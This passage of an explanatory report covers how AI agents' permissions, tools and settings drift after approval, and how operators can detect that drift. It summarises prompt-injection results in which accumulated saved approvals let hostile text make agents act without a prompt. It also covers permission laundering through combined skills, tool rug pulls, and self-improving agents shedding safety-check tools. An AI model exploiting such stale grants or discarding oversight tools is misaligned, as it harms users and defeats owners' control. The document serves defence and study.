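Does this extra permission lead to harm? The team took 508 cases from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which hostile text tries to divert an agent from its user's task, and added between 0 and 64 harmless earlier tasks whose approvals carried over at the level of whole tools. They fixed each history without checking whether it would cover the later attack, so any overlap was accidental. An attack succeeds only if the model attempts the harmful action, the action runs without a prompt, and the action then has its intended effect. The overall rate is the product of those three probabilities. These are the results for GPT-4.1:

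| Earlier harmless tasks | Model attempts the action | Attempt runs unasked | Action then succeeds | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.8% | 0% | | 0% |
| 1 | 39.3% | 17.3% | 78.0% | 5.3% |
| 8 | 39.9% | 67.0% | 65.5% | 17.5% |
| 64 | 40.8% | 99.5% | 68.7% | 27.9% |

The attempt rate hardly changed, with no systematic rise across the six models. Nearly all of the increase came from attempts that no longer triggered a prompt. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's attempt rate fell from 90.3% to 47.6%, yet its overall rate rose from zero to 35.1%. Claude Sonnet 5 made one attempt in 508 cases at each history length and never succeeded, so a resistant model can keep the surplus permission harmless for a while. Switching to another model later would remove that protection but leave every saved rule in place.

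The model doesn't receive the list of grants, so its attempts need not change as the list grows. A test of what the model tries to do could therefore pass every month while the consequences of one bad attempt get steadily worse. The zero in the first row somewhat overstates how well prompts protect users, because the experiment blocked every action that reached a prompt, whereas a real user might have clicked "Yes".

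### Narrower grants and shorter ones

The team compared ways of limiting what an approval covers, using the same 64-task histories for each. The table shows the range across the four models that the attacks affected. The drawbacks on the right are inferred from how each rule works, because the experiment measured attacks but not prompts.

| What carries over from an approval | Successful attacks | Cost |
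|---|---|---|
| Any use of the same tool | 11.4% to 35.1% | Fewest prompts |
| The same tool within a scope, such as mail to one company's domain | 1.6% to 11.6% | A prompt for each new domain |
| The same tool on the same item, such as mail to one recipient | 1.2% to 3.9% | A prompt for each new recipient |
| Whatever a policy written for the current task allows (Progent) | 0% to 0.9% | A model has to write each policy, and may get it wrong |
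| Nothing beyond the current task's own actions (PAuth) | 0% | Fresh approval in every later task |

The zero for PAuth was guaranteed, because every attack in the set needed an action outside the current task. It also depends on giving up reusable approvals. An agent that sends the same report every Monday would have to ask for approval every Monday, and a task scheduled at night would ask when nobody was there to answer.

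Exact matching fixes the wording of an approved action, but what the action does can still change. A rule for `python3 runner.py` permits whatever `runner.py` contains on the day it runs. In 55 live cases where the approved action stayed the same and its surroundings changed, saved approvals raised attack success by an average of 24.9 percentage points across Codex, Gemini CLI and Goose. Goose was vulnerable to the most kinds of change, and Codex showed only limited increases.

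A grant can also expire partway through a task. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes a monitor called PORTICO that opens access for one subgoal and closes it when a defined event occurs. In one example, an agent adding a timeout setting to a program finds that it needs a second source file. PORTICO checks the request against a written contract for the task, grants access to the file, and withdraws that access once the tests pass. On tasks designed to test whether closed access could be reused, PORTICO rejected all 10 attempts. A comparison system that issued the same grants at the same times but never withdrew them permitted all 10. Both systems completed the legitimate work equally well.

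Those are small, controlled tasks, and somebody has to write the contract, including the event that ends each grant. That event is easy to specify when it is "the tests pass" and much harder when it is "Dana no longer needs help with her newsletter". However, *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that companies settled for permissions by job role because nobody could reissue a person's access for every task, whereas software can compute an agent's permissions from the text of its task. But the text doesn't always contain enough information. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) points out that an agent's needs can change as the work reveals new subgoals, so the owner either grants too much in advance or accepts interruptions.

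Few researchers have studied what happens to an agent's permissions after they are granted. Only 72 of the 435 works that Ding and colleagues surveyed deal with authority. They found mechanisms to grant and check permissions, but almost none to revoke them or make them expire.

### Access kept after its last use

An agent may hold excess access because it received a permission too early, kept one too long, or never needed it. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CreepScope*, provide measures that keep these apart, which matters because they have different remedies. At each step of a task, the method lists every permission the agent could use and subtracts those the step requires. Adding up what remains over all steps gives the capability-step exposure:

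CSE = Σₜ |Aₜ \ Pₜ|

Aₜ is the set of permissions available to the agent at step t, Pₜ is the set that step t requires, and the bars denote the number of permissions in Aₜ that are not in Pₜ. Stale-after-use exposure counts only permissions that an earlier step needed and no remaining step needs. Never-required exposure counts permissions that no step needs. Residual privilege debt is the number of permissions still available after the task ends.

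In the paper's example, an agent reads a file (R), changes a configuration (C) and sends a message (M). The first row below adds a permission to delete files (D), which the task never uses.

| How the agent gets access | Within reach at steps 1, 2, 3 | Total exposure | Stale after use | Never required | Residual debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, throughout | RCMD, RCMD, RCMD | 3+3+3 = 9 | 0+1+2 = 3 | 1+1+1 = 3 | 4 |
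| The task's needs, from the start | RCM, RCM, RCM | 2+2+2 = 6 | 0+1+2 = 3 | 0 | 3 |
| On first need, then kept | R, RC, RCM | 0+1+2 = 3 | 0+1+2 = 3 | 0 | 3 |
| One step at a time | R, C, M | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing the delete permission and delaying the other grants cuts total exposure from 9 to 3, but stale exposure stays at 3. The same happened in the team's 12 longer workflows, where average exposure was 117.3 with full access, 26.0 when the agent started with only the permissions the task needed, and 13.0 when it received each permission on first need. Stale exposure was 13.0 in all three cases. An operator who trims an agent's initial access could therefore report a large improvement without reducing leftover access, which falls only when permissions expire or are revoked.

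Yu and colleagues also had a small model, Qwen2 7B, run one simulated mail task in which hostile text asked for a second message to an outsider. The model tried to send it in all 12 such runs. The message went out in all nine runs where the permission persisted and in none of the three where it had expired, and the agent finished its assigned work every time. This fits the AgentDojo results but covers only one task and one model. The one-step policy scores zero by design, because the researchers supplied it with each step's exact requirements. No workflow needed the same permission twice, retried a step, or branched, and those are the situations where quick expiry would annoy people most.

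These measures are hard to apply to an agent that runs for months, mainly because it has no final step. Nobody can say that a permission has had its last use, only that the agent hasn't used it for a while. Agents probably have plenty of unused access. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites one vendor's analysis of cloud systems in which accounts used 1% of their permissions, and a study that found 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows had more access than they needed. These figures describe ordinary cloud accounts and scripts, so they may not carry over to agents. Even if an agent used a permission recently, it may not have needed it. In another study that the paper cites, 6 of 11 agents chose a tool with more privilege than the job required in over 30% of cases.

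### Why tool collections rarely shrink

Skills and tool connections accumulate for a similar reason. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) calls the pattern a capability ratchet. An agent that improves itself keeps whatever helped it finish tasks, and removing a tool almost never raises its score. The paper describes an exception for tools that check inputs or permissions. These tools slow the work and sometimes block it, so a process that rewards only finished tasks tends to discard them.

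Lin and colleagues go too far in calling the growth effectively irreversible, since an owner can uninstall a skill and the SafeEvolve safeguard retires skills that lead to harm. But owners, like agents, have more incentive to keep tools than to remove them. A missing tool causes an error the same day, while a surplus one causes no visible trouble until somebody misuses it. Deleting a surplus tool also carries a small risk of breaking a job the owner has forgotten about, so it is easier to leave each one alone, even for an owner who would never have approved the whole collection.

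### Permitted actions that combine

A longer list of tools also gives an agent more ways to combine them. In *ChainCaps*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent that reads a confidential document, summarises it and sends the summary to an outside address. The agent has permission for each action, so checking each tool call separately reveals nothing wrong. They call this permission laundering.

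*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) gives a simple proof, using three capabilities, that checking each component separately can't guarantee that the whole is safe, however good the individual checks are. For example, if leaking data requires both reading private files and sending messages, an agent that can only read the files can't leak anything, and neither can an agent that can only send messages, but an agent with both capabilities can.

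In *When Safe Skills Collide*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) scanned 1,520 skills from ClawHub for eight capabilities, such as reading files, contacting the network and starting programs, and for ten risky combinations of them. More than half of the skills, 869, contained a risky combination on their own. The other 651 passed individually, but the scanner flagged 22.25% of the 211,575 pairs they form.

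That figure greatly overstates the danger, because the scanner matches text patterns and often misreads a skill. A person, assisted by two models, reviewed 200 of the flagged matches. About 18.2% of matches were real risks, after weighting by how common each combination was. The most common alarm, reading files plus sending data out, was a real risk in only 2 of the 20 cases reviewed. The researchers' best estimate is that about 4% of all pairs are risky, assuming that matches within a pair tend to be right or wrong together. That is still a lot for an agent with many skills, since adding a thirty-first skill creates 30 new pairs.

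Installing a risky combination of skills doesn't make the agent use it. The team directly asked models to download and run a script, and changed only which skills were installed. Six models complied in 17 of 18 trials with no skills installed, and in 11 of 18 with a pair that formed a risky combination. As with saved approvals, the model still makes the decision, and the installed skills determine what a bad decision could affect.

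### What an operator can count each week

None of this growth requires a sophisticated detector. An operator can count live grants, grants that have gone unused, and combinations that became possible since the last count. In an invented week, the figures for Dana's newsletter agent might look like this:

| Count | Last week | This week | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live grants | 14 | 19 | Dana approved one chained command, which saved five rules |
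| Grants unused for 30 days | 4 | 6 | Two rules date from a website move that has finished |
| New combinations | 0 | 1 | A new skill reads customer orders, and the agent could already email outsiders |

Live grants are the easiest to find. Claude Code's `/permissions` command lists every rule and the file it came from, and the other agents keep theirs in readable files. Counting the rules can mislead, because one grant for the whole shell gives more access than forty grants for exact commands. It helps to keep a fixed list of commands that should always cause a prompt, such as deleting a folder or publishing a page, and count how many would now run without one. Codex's `codex execpolicy check` command tests a proposed command against the saved rules without running it.

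A reviewer can find unused grants by comparing each rule with the log of the agent's actions and noting when the rule last matched. A thirty-day limit is arbitrary and would wrongly flag a grant used by a job that runs once a year. An unused grant is therefore a reason to ask what it is for, which is much easier to answer if whoever saved the grant recorded the reason.

To check combinations, the operator lists what the agent can do with all its tools together, before and after the week's changes, and looks for newly completed pairs, such as reading private data and sending messages. Wang, Qian and colleagues' checker does this in under a millisecond per installed skill. But most personal agents can read some files and send some messages from the first day, so a count of new pairs defined that broadly would stay at zero. Dana can catch the new skill only because the table specifies the source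 (customer orders) and the destination (people outside the business).

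## How can an approved tool change after approval?

Counting grants and combinations each week doesn't detect changes to the tools themselves. Outside parties publish or run many of the tools an agent uses, and they can change a tool after the owner has approved it. Dana's agent could have the same list of tools in June as in May even though one of them now does something new. The change may be an ordinary update or a "rug pull", in which a publisher wins trust with a harmless tool and later makes it malicious.

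### What the agent sees of a tool

When an agent connects to a tool server, its client (the software that manages the connection) requests a list of tools and gives their definitions to the model. In the current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the main parts of a definition are a name, a plain-language description and an input schema, which lists the arguments the tool accepts. In the specification's example, `get_weather` has the description "Get current weather information for a location" and takes one argument, a city name or zip code. The model chooses tools and fills in arguments from this text. It doesn't see the program that answers the call, which may be a package on the owner's machine or a service on someone else's.

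Suppose Dana approves an invented tool, `check_links`, which takes a newsletter draft and returns any broken links. It could change in several ways.

| What changes | Does the definition change? | Do the answers change? |
|---|---|---|
| The publisher adds "include the subscriber list" to the description | Yes | Not necessarily |
| The publisher adds an optional field for customer names | Yes | Not necessarily |
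| The service starts keeping a copy of every draft | No | No |
| An update makes the tool miss broken links to one website | No | Only for drafts that link to that site |
| The publisher moves the service to another host | No | Not necessarily |

Each of these changes could be innocent. The publisher might keep drafts to investigate bugs, or move to a cheaper host. Dana would still want to know about the changes because she didn't agree to any of them.

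The Model Context Protocol offers little help in detecting changes to an approved tool. The specification lets a server's tool list change and recommends, but does not require, that the server notify clients. Under the July 2026 revision, summarised in Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), only clients that have subscribed to these notices receive them. A notice contains no details of the change, so the client has to fetch the list again and compare it with the previous one. Tool definitions have no field for a version number or a signature. If a publisher changes only the code behind a definition, the list stays the same, so the recommendation to notify clients does not apply.

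### How often published servers change

The official MCP registry is a public catalogue of tool servers. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) collected all 21,643 entries in August 2026 and compared successive versions of the 8,900 servers that had published more than one. The comparison covered 37,160 transitions from one version to the next over about eleven months. Of these 8,900 servers, 51.09% changed their description, packages or remote address at least once. The percentages below count servers, not transitions, and one server can appear in several rows.

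| Kind of change | What happened | Servers affected |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | The publisher offered a new package or address alongside the old ones | 20.96% |
| Breaking | The publisher withdrew a package or address | 15.67% |
| Silent semantic | The identifiers stayed the same, but the description or destination changed | 40.58% |

The silent figure is less alarming than it sounds because it includes any rewritten description, and 36.43% of the servers had one. The registry caps these descriptions at 100 characters, so many of the changes may just be new marketing copy. The 370 servers (4.16%) that kept their name but moved their remote address to a different host are more worrying. Kraishan expects that most were routine migrations, but neither the registry nor an installed client can distinguish a migration from a takeover.

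Openly malicious tool descriptions appear to be rare. A scan of source code from 14,353 servers found no tool descriptions with overt hidden instructions, although the scanner matched text patterns and would miss disguised ones. Servers with silent changes had about three times the odds of a serious security finding, but this is a correlation, and manual checks confirmed only 56% of the scanner's findings across all categories. Kraishan thinks careless maintenance probably explains both the changes and the weaknesses.

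None of these figures measures changes to tool definitions, because the registry doesn't store the definitions. Its records contain a description of each server and its location, and the running server supplies the definitions when a client asks for them. According to the Model Context Protocol's registry documentation, each version record is immutable, but this applies only to the listing. The publisher of a remote server can rewrite every tool without publishing a new version. Kraishan recovered 69,027 tool definitions from source code, but only from a single point in time, so they don't show how the definitions changed.

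Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, followed the same registry for 89 days and found much less change than Kraishan did. About three quarters of servers never changed their listing, and only 3.3% of descriptions changed within 30 days. The two results are compatible because Kraishan's percentages exclude servers that had published only one version, which were the majority. Among 5,594 servers that Bharti followed from arrival, description changes fell from 3.6 per 1,000 server-days in the first week to 0.7 by the tenth week.

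Although changes are so concentrated, a server's past changes are only a limited guide to which servers will change next. Bharti ranked servers by their past changes and measured how many later changes rechecking the top 5% would catch. It would have caught only about 20% of the servers already in the registry whose descriptions later changed. The share falls to about 10% of all servers whose descriptions changed, because roughly half of those joined the registry after the ranking. Servers with an earlier description change were more likely to have another, at 13.8% compared with 2.8% for the rest. But only 5% of servers had any earlier description change, so the ranking has little information about the others.

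Bharti instead recommends rechecking a description whenever its text changes and periodically checking the whole catalogue. Across 19,000 servers, descriptions changed about 39 times a day. An owner with twenty connected tools can check them all without a ranking.

Bharti's data also covers only the short registry descriptions. However, the descriptions of 861 servers include a tool count, which gives some indication of changes to the tools themselves. Over the 89 days, those counts rose 248 times and fell 17 times, and one went from 8 to 27 in a day. If an owner approved that server when it listed 8 tools, their agent might now have access to 27.

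### Fingerprinting the definition

The simplest defence is to record exactly what the owner approved. A cryptographic hash turns text of any length into a short fingerprint that changes if even one character changes, and nobody can feasibly write a second text with the same fingerprint. When Dana approves `check_links`, her client hashes the tool's definition and stores the result with her approval. The client hashes the definition again each time it fetches the tool list. If the hash has changed, it blocks the tool and asks her to review it. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* specifies a similar check in software that sits between the agent and its tool servers, with a "drift alert" when a tool's schema differs from its stored baseline.

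The hash should cover the whole definition, including the input schema, because a schema can have its own nested descriptions, which the model also reads (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026, *MCP-38*). The client also needs to keep the approved text, since a hash shows that something changed but not what. Both hashes must come from text prepared in the same way. Bharti's first check of a working scanner flagged 781 outdated verdicts, of which 34 were false alarms because one program removed stray spaces before hashing and the other didn't.

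A definition hash would detect the new sentence about the subscriber list and the new field for customer names. It would miss the other three changes in Dana's table because they leave the definition unchanged. Kraishan suggests that clients also pin the server's host and the hash of any installed package. That would detect a move to another host or a replaced package, but not a code change in a remote service that stays at the same address.

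### Signed versions and renewed approval

A hash shows that a definition has changed since approval, but it can't show who wrote the definition in the first place. Bhatt, Narajala and Habler (2025), in *ETDI*, propose that publishers sign each definition with a private key and give it a new version number whenever it changes. The client then checks a tool in this order:

1. It verifies the signature with the publisher's public key, and rejects the tool if the check fails.
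2. It looks up the version that the user last approved. If the user has never approved the tool, it asks.
3. If the version number is the same, it compares hashes, and asks again if the content differs.
4. If the version is newer, it asks for fresh approval. If it is older, the client's policy determines whether to allow it, warn the user or block it.
5. It stores the approved version, its hash and its permissions for next time.

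The signature stops an impostor from passing off a copy of a trusted tool's description as the original, unless the impostor steals the publisher's key. It gives much less protection against the publisher. In the paper's example of a rug pull, a "Daily Wallpaper" tool keeps its name and version number while its publisher changes the server code to search the user's documents for financial keywords and upload the matches. If the publisher leaves the definition alone, the signature is valid and the hash matches, so nothing triggers a new request for the user's approval.

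Bhatt and colleagues partly address this by letting the definition include a hash of the service's API contract, which formally describes the requests the service accepts and the responses it returns. The hash would reveal a change to the declared interface. But a tool can upload files in the background without any change to its contract. The publisher also supplies the hash, so a dishonest publisher could leave the old one in place.

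ETDI has a demonstration implementation, but the paper reports no measurements of how well it works. ETDI also requires publishers to manage keys and client developers to add the checks, whereas any client can hash tool definitions without anyone else's cooperation.

### Testing what the tool returns

The client has to call a tool to find changes behind an unchanged definition. *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this with test calls, or probes. When the owner approves a tool, ProbeID generates up to 512 valid inputs from the tool's schema, such as extreme values and different combinations of optional fields, and records the responses. Later it sends a secret selection of the same inputs and compares the new responses with the recorded ones, after removing details that always vary, such as timestamps.

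Each comparison gives a distance d between 0 (identical) and 1 (completely different), and ProbeID averages them over m probes. For a tool that always gives the same answer to the same input, it accepts the tool if

(1/m) Σ dᵢ ≤ √( ln(2/δ) / 2m )

where δ is the error rate the operator will tolerate. With δ = 0.05, the limit is 0.24 for 32 probes and 0.06 for 512. The number of probes therefore determines how small a change ProbeID can catch. In one experiment, altered unit-conversion tools had average distances of 0.13 to 0.18, so they passed with 32 probes and failed with 512.

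In that experiment, the team gave 16 tasks in mathematics, unit conversion, medical calculations and scientific computing to an agent running on Qwen2.5-32B. They replaced the tool servers with versions that had the same definitions but returned some wrong values. They then repeated the agent's calls on the original servers to see which answers were wrong.

| | Without ProbeID | With ProbeID |
|---|---|---|
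| Calls checked against the original servers | 1,476 | 1,159 |
| Corrupted calls | 93 (6.3%) | 20 (1.7%) |
| Calls refused | 0 | 102 |
| Tasks with at least one corrupted call | 15 of 16 | 9 of 16 |
| Task success | 100% | 100% |

ProbeID cut corrupted calls by more than three quarters, and the number of affected tasks fell from 15 to 9 in all three repetitions. It refused no genuine tools when the original servers were in place. The last row shows that the agent completed at least as many tasks with ProbeID as without it. However, the benchmark recorded full success even when 15 of the 16 tasks had received wrong values, so a full success score doesn't show that the values were correct.

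All 20 remaining corrupted calls went to two tools whose changes no probe triggered. One calculates the determinant of a matrix that the agent stored earlier. The probes referred to matrices that nobody had created, so the original and altered versions both returned a message that the matrix didn't exist. The other tool converts units in batches, and ProbeID could generate only seven different inputs for it, none of which involved an altered conversion. Sending more of the same probes would not have detected either change.

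Probing also requires many extra calls. ProbeID made 126,428 probe calls in a run where the agent itself made 1,323. Counting any difference in a response as a full mismatch, instead of scoring how different it was, reduced this to 8,412 probe calls and gave similar protection, with 22 corrupted calls and 8 affected tasks. However, the team picked that setting after seeing earlier results, and exact matching works less well for tools whose answers vary naturally.

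Probes can't detect changes that never show up in a tool's responses. If `check_links` kept a copy of every draft and still returned the right links, it would pass every probe. A publisher who learned the probes could also make the tool answer them correctly and misbehave on all other requests. Because probes run the tool, Chen and colleagues limit them to read-only tools and disposable test copies. Dana couldn't safely probe a live tool that sends email.

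The team also tracked 59 tools on 16 real servers for eleven weeks, holding every server at a fixed version. Seven tools still changed their responses, and none of the changes looked malicious. Three were weather tools whose responses changed with the weather. Another three changed after the team reinstalled the same versions, because the installer had chosen a different release of a library they depend on. When the team applied the exact-match check to the final responses, it refused only three of the seven tools. Three of the four it accepted had only one recorded probe. With m = 1 the limit is 1.36, which no distance can exceed, so the check could not have refused them.

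A refused change may still be legitimate. In a separate test, ProbeID's scored comparison used a stricter limit and refused every legitimate update that changed a tool's answers. After a refusal, someone has to decide whether to accept the new behaviour and record a new set of responses.

The seventh tool, which recommends pages from Amazon's cloud documentation, changed more gradually. The distance between its responses and the recorded ones was 0.10 after one day, 0.54 after 22 days and 1.00 by day 55, while its version number stayed the same. The team could see the full extent of the change only because they kept comparing new responses with the original ones.

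## How is an agent compared with an approved baseline?

Comparing new versions with the original is useful for an agent's whole persistent state as well as for one tool's responses. System administrators have compared servers this way since the early 1990s. They record what a machine should look like, and a program repeatedly checks the machine against that record and corrects or reports any difference. This method, which engineers call reconciliation, works well for an agent's permissions and settings but badly for its memory, because nobody can write down in advance what an agent ought to have learned.

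### How reconciliation developed

Kim and Spafford (1994), in *Experiences with Tripwire*, describe a free program they released in November 1992 to help administrators find files that an intruder had altered. The administrator chooses which files to watch, and Tripwire stores each file's owner, permissions, size and content fingerprint in a baseline database. On later runs, it builds a new database, compares it with the baseline, and lists every added, deleted or changed file.

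Each file also has a mask, which specifies what may change without a report. A log, for example, may be allowed to grow but not shrink. Tripwire reads the masks from the stored baseline, which should be on a disk that an intruder can't write to. If it read them from the current configuration file, an intruder could alter a file and then edit its mask to hide the change.

By early 1994 thousands of sites were running Tripwire, and Kim and Spafford knew of at least seven cases where it had exposed an intruder. They also had dozens of reports from administrators who had found unexpected changes, sometimes to hundreds of programs, and then learned that a colleague had made them without telling anyone. Both kinds of report were volunteered, so they can't be used to calculate a detection rate. But the changes made by colleagues are closer to an agent owner's problem, since most drift comes from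 someone who was allowed to make the edit.

Tripwire only reports differences. Many later systems also correct them. Kubernetes, which runs programs across groups of machines, does this with control loops, which Kubernetes' *Controllers* compares to a thermostat. The temperature on the dial is the desired state, the temperature of the room is the current state, and the heater closes the gap. The general loop is short:

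```
repeat on a schedule:
    declared = read the approved version
    actual   = read what exists now
    for each item in declared or actual:
        if the two versions differ:
            restore the declared version, or report the difference
```

OpenGitOps, a standards project founded by several large software companies, turned this into four principles. Engineers write down the desired state of the system rather than the steps for building it. They store this declaration so that nobody can alter old versions. Software fetches the declaration automatically. It also continuously compares the declaration with the real system and tries to apply it.

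The last step in the loop, correcting the differences, is optional. Argo CD, which applies these principles to Kubernetes, checks for differences every three minutes by default. According to Argo CD's *Automated Sync Policy*, it doesn't undo changes that somebody makes directly on the running system unless the operator turns that on. Deleting items that are no longer in the declaration is a separate option, also off by default.

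Terraform builds cloud infrastructure from a written configuration of what should exist, and it records what it last found in a "state file". In an example from HashiCorp's *Manage resource drift*, someone manually swaps the firewall rules on a server. A "refresh-only" plan shows the difference without acting on it, while an ordinary run would try to put the old rules back. If the operator accepts the refresh-only result, Terraform updates the state file but not the configuration, so the next ordinary run would still try to reverse the swap. HashiCorp's *Run a refresh-only operation* explains that somebody has to decide whether to write the new value into the configuration or restore the old one.

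An agent's owner likewise needs separate records for the latest snapshot and the approved baseline. If one file serves as both, saving a new snapshot approves everything in it.

### Sorting an agent's state by how strictly to check it

An agent's owner can declare only some of the agent's state, whereas a server's administrator can declare nearly everything that matters about the server. Comparing an agent with its baseline therefore requires different tests for the declared and undeclared parts.

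| Class | Examples | Test | If the test fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must match exactly | Grants, server addresses, tool fingerprints, choice of model, rules about when to ask | Same as the baseline | Restore or block, and report |
| Must stay within bounds | Scheduled tasks, file sizes, number of skills | Inside limits the operator set | Report |
| Free to change | Most memory, daily logs, notes about style | No test of content | Does not apply; keep dated copies |

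Grants belong in the first class partly because removing one by mistake does little harm. If the loop removes a grant that the owner wanted, the agent asks for permission once more. Keeping a grant that the owner didn't want can do much more harm, and the harm can spread. *Modify AI Agent Configuration*, an entry in MITRE's public catalogue of attack techniques, warns that a malicious change to a configuration file outlasts the agent running at the time and affects every other agent that shares the file.

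Bounds suit items that should change a little. An owner might allow up to five scheduled tasks, each running at most hourly, and cap MEMORY.md at 20,000 characters, the length at which OpenClaw starts truncating it. Limiting the number and frequency of tasks is not enough, as Moltbook's single line in HEARTBEAT.md showed, so the limits should also cover what a task may do, such as which outside addresses it may contact.

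A baseline check can allow an agent's memory to change and still monitor the file. Tripwire has a mask for ordinary logs that ignores their size and contents but reports a change of owner or permissions. With the same mask on MEMORY.md, the agent could write anything to the file, but Tripwire would raise an alarm if another user of the machine gained permission to edit it.

The loop also has to cover items that exist now but have no entry in the baseline. Terraform detects changes to resources it already manages but can't discover resources created by other means, as Yang, Guan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents*. A check that examined only an agent's approved skills would likewise miss a new skill folder.

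Instruction files are the hardest to fit into a baseline because people change them often. *Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025) traced the history of 2,303 instruction files in 1,925 open-source projects.

| | Claude Code | Codex | GitHub Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files modified in more than one commit (a saved set of changes) | 67.0% | 59.4% | 59.8% |
| Median gap between commits | 23.8 hours | 22.3 hours | 68.0 hours |

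The edits were mostly small additions. The median commit to a Claude Code file added 57 words, and median deletions were below 15 words for all three tools. The team also read 100 commits made after the files were created, and 92 of them added, reworded or removed an instruction. An exact-match check on these files would therefore raise alerts often, usually because an instruction had changed. A typical file changes less often than the one-day gap suggests, because heavily edited files contribute most of the gaps. The files also come from shared coding projects, so an agent that edits its own SOUL.md could behave quite differently.

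Skills change in much the same way, and some evidence shows which edits affect models' answers. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skill Evolution*, found that maintainers had revised at least 40% of 7,959 sampled skill files. They compared the first and last versions of 2,608 revised skills, and 55% had gained or lost a constraint, a conditional rule or a numbered step. They then gave 16 open-weight models requests to which an added rule applied. The share of answers that followed the rule was 41 percentage points higher with the new version than with the old one. Most of the gain came from rules that named a command or file path the old version had not mentioned. Deleting a rule lowered compliance with it by 27 to 33 points in the eight models tested. Revisions that changed only prose or examples shifted compliance with the existing rules by less than 2 points in four models.

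A comparison report could therefore list new rules, deleted rules and unfamiliar commands first, and reworded explanations last. But the experiment covered rules for coding work, so a reworded explanation might matter more in a file about when to ask permission. An owner can also split the file, putting the few lines about permission in a short file that must match the baseline exactly, and advice on tone and lessons from past work in another that the agent may edit.

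### Normalising files before comparing them

Software often rewrites a file without changing its meaning. For example, a permissions file might list `npm test` before `git status` one week and after it the next, with a new date in a "last used" field. A plain text comparison would report several changed lines even though the agent's permissions are the same.

Argo CD's *Diffing Customization* describes the same problem on servers. One program writes a processor allowance as "100m" and another as "0.1", which is the same amount. A controller may reorder a list. Some templates generate a random value each time they run, so the declared and actual versions never match.

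Converting both versions to a standard form before comparing them solves this problem. For a settings file, the program reads the text into named fields, sorts any list whose order has no meaning, writes numbers and dates in one format, and drops fields that change on every run. In the permissions file above, sorting the two commands and dropping the "last used" date leaves no differences to report.

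Normalising can also hide real changes. If software applies the first matching rule in a list, moving a rule can change what the agent may do. Order matters in prose too, since "ask Ruth, then send the invoice" and "send the invoice, then ask Ruth" contain the same words. For instruction files, it is safer to normalise only spacing and line endings.

Drift can go unnoticed in any field that the comparison skips. Argo CD lets operators ignore all fields that a particular program controls, which makes sense when that program is a trusted component of Kubernetes. Doing the same for an agent would mean ignoring everything the agent wrote itself, which would hide much of what the owner wants to find.

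### Six changes in six weeks

In an invented example, a piano teacher called Ruth has an agent that handles lesson bookings. When she approves its baseline, the agent can read one mailbox, used only for bookings, and draft replies. It asks her before sending anything and works only when she messages it. Over the next six weeks, she or the agent makes one change a week.

| Week | Latest change | Reason at the time | Where it is stored |
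|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent can read mail labelled "Lessons" in Ruth's personal account | Some parents write to her there | Tool connection |
| 2 | It can read the whole personal inbox | The label missed several replies | Settings |
| 3 | It checks mail every day at 7 a.m. | Ruth saw a cancellation too late | Scheduled task |
| 4 | The tool that sends mail runs without a prompt | Ruth approved a reminder and chose not to be asked again | Grant |
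| 5 | "Ask before sending any message" becomes "Ask before sending anything unusual" | The agent kept asking about routine reminders | AGENTS.md |
| 6 | "Ruth wants every message answered the same day" | She complained about a late reply | MEMORY.md |

Someone who reviews only the latest change reads one row a week. In week 6, they see a single sentence about answering promptly, which few people would question. At seven the next morning, the agent could read a message from Ruth's doctor and answer it while she sleeps.

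Weeks 4 and 5 show how a careful person can miss this. Ruth dropped the prompt in week 4, which seemed safe because the instructions still told the agent to ask. When she relaxed those instructions in week 5, that seemed safe too, because she had forgotten the prompt was gone.

The comparison with the baseline puts all the changes on one page. It is easier to understand if it describes what the agent can do and not just which lines are different:

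| Question | Approved baseline | After week 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose mail can the agent read? | The bookings mailbox | The bookings mailbox and all of Ruth's personal mail |
| Whom can it write to without a prompt? | Nobody | Anyone |
| When does it work with nobody present? | Never | Every day at 7 a.m. |
| What must it ask about? | Every message | "Anything unusual" |

Ruth would probably refuse everything in the right-hand column if it came as a single request. The table omits the week 6 note because the note is in memory, which is allowed to change. The comparison is still enough to warn her, because by week 5 the agent could already read everything and write to anyone, and the note only makes it more likely to do so.

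Limiting the size of each change would not have helped, because each of Ruth's six edits is small. Limiting their total size would probably fail too, because together they come to a few dozen words.

Red Hat's *Managing Configuration Drift*, the manual for an older server-management product, describes both kinds of comparison. A "rolling" snapshot compares files with the previous version and sends one alert for each set of changes. A "pinned" snapshot compares them with a fixed baseline and repeats the alert at every check until the files match again. By default, the product deletes unpinned snapshots after 31 days. With that setting, unless Ruth had pinned her original configuration, it would be gone by the end of week 6 and nobody could make the comparison in the second table.

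Comparing an agent with a pinned baseline misses changes that are reversed before the next check. If the agent gains a permission on Monday and loses it on Thursday, a check on Sunday finds no difference. An owner therefore also needs a log of individual changes, or checks frequent enough to catch short-lived ones.

### Current practice with agents

AWS's *AGENTOPS02-BP02 Implement configuration drift detection and remediation* similarly advises companies that run agents on its cloud to decide first which record is authoritative, because drift detection has nothing to compare against if the approved settings exist only in a wiki or someone's command history. It recommends defining ordinary infrastructure in version-controlled code and keeping system prompts, guardrail settings, tool permissions and decision boundaries in a separate versioned store. Any change to the live system needs a written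 reason and a sign-off.

To catch drift that builds up over months, AWS also recommends taking scheduled snapshots of the development, testing and live environments, comparing them, and sending an alert for any difference that didn't come from an approved change. This comparison will miss an unwise permission that a team has copied into all three, so each environment also needs to be compared with its own approved baseline. Someone with one agent on a home computer can compare it only with the baseline. The guidance doesn't cover memory, and it gives no figures on how much drift the method catches.

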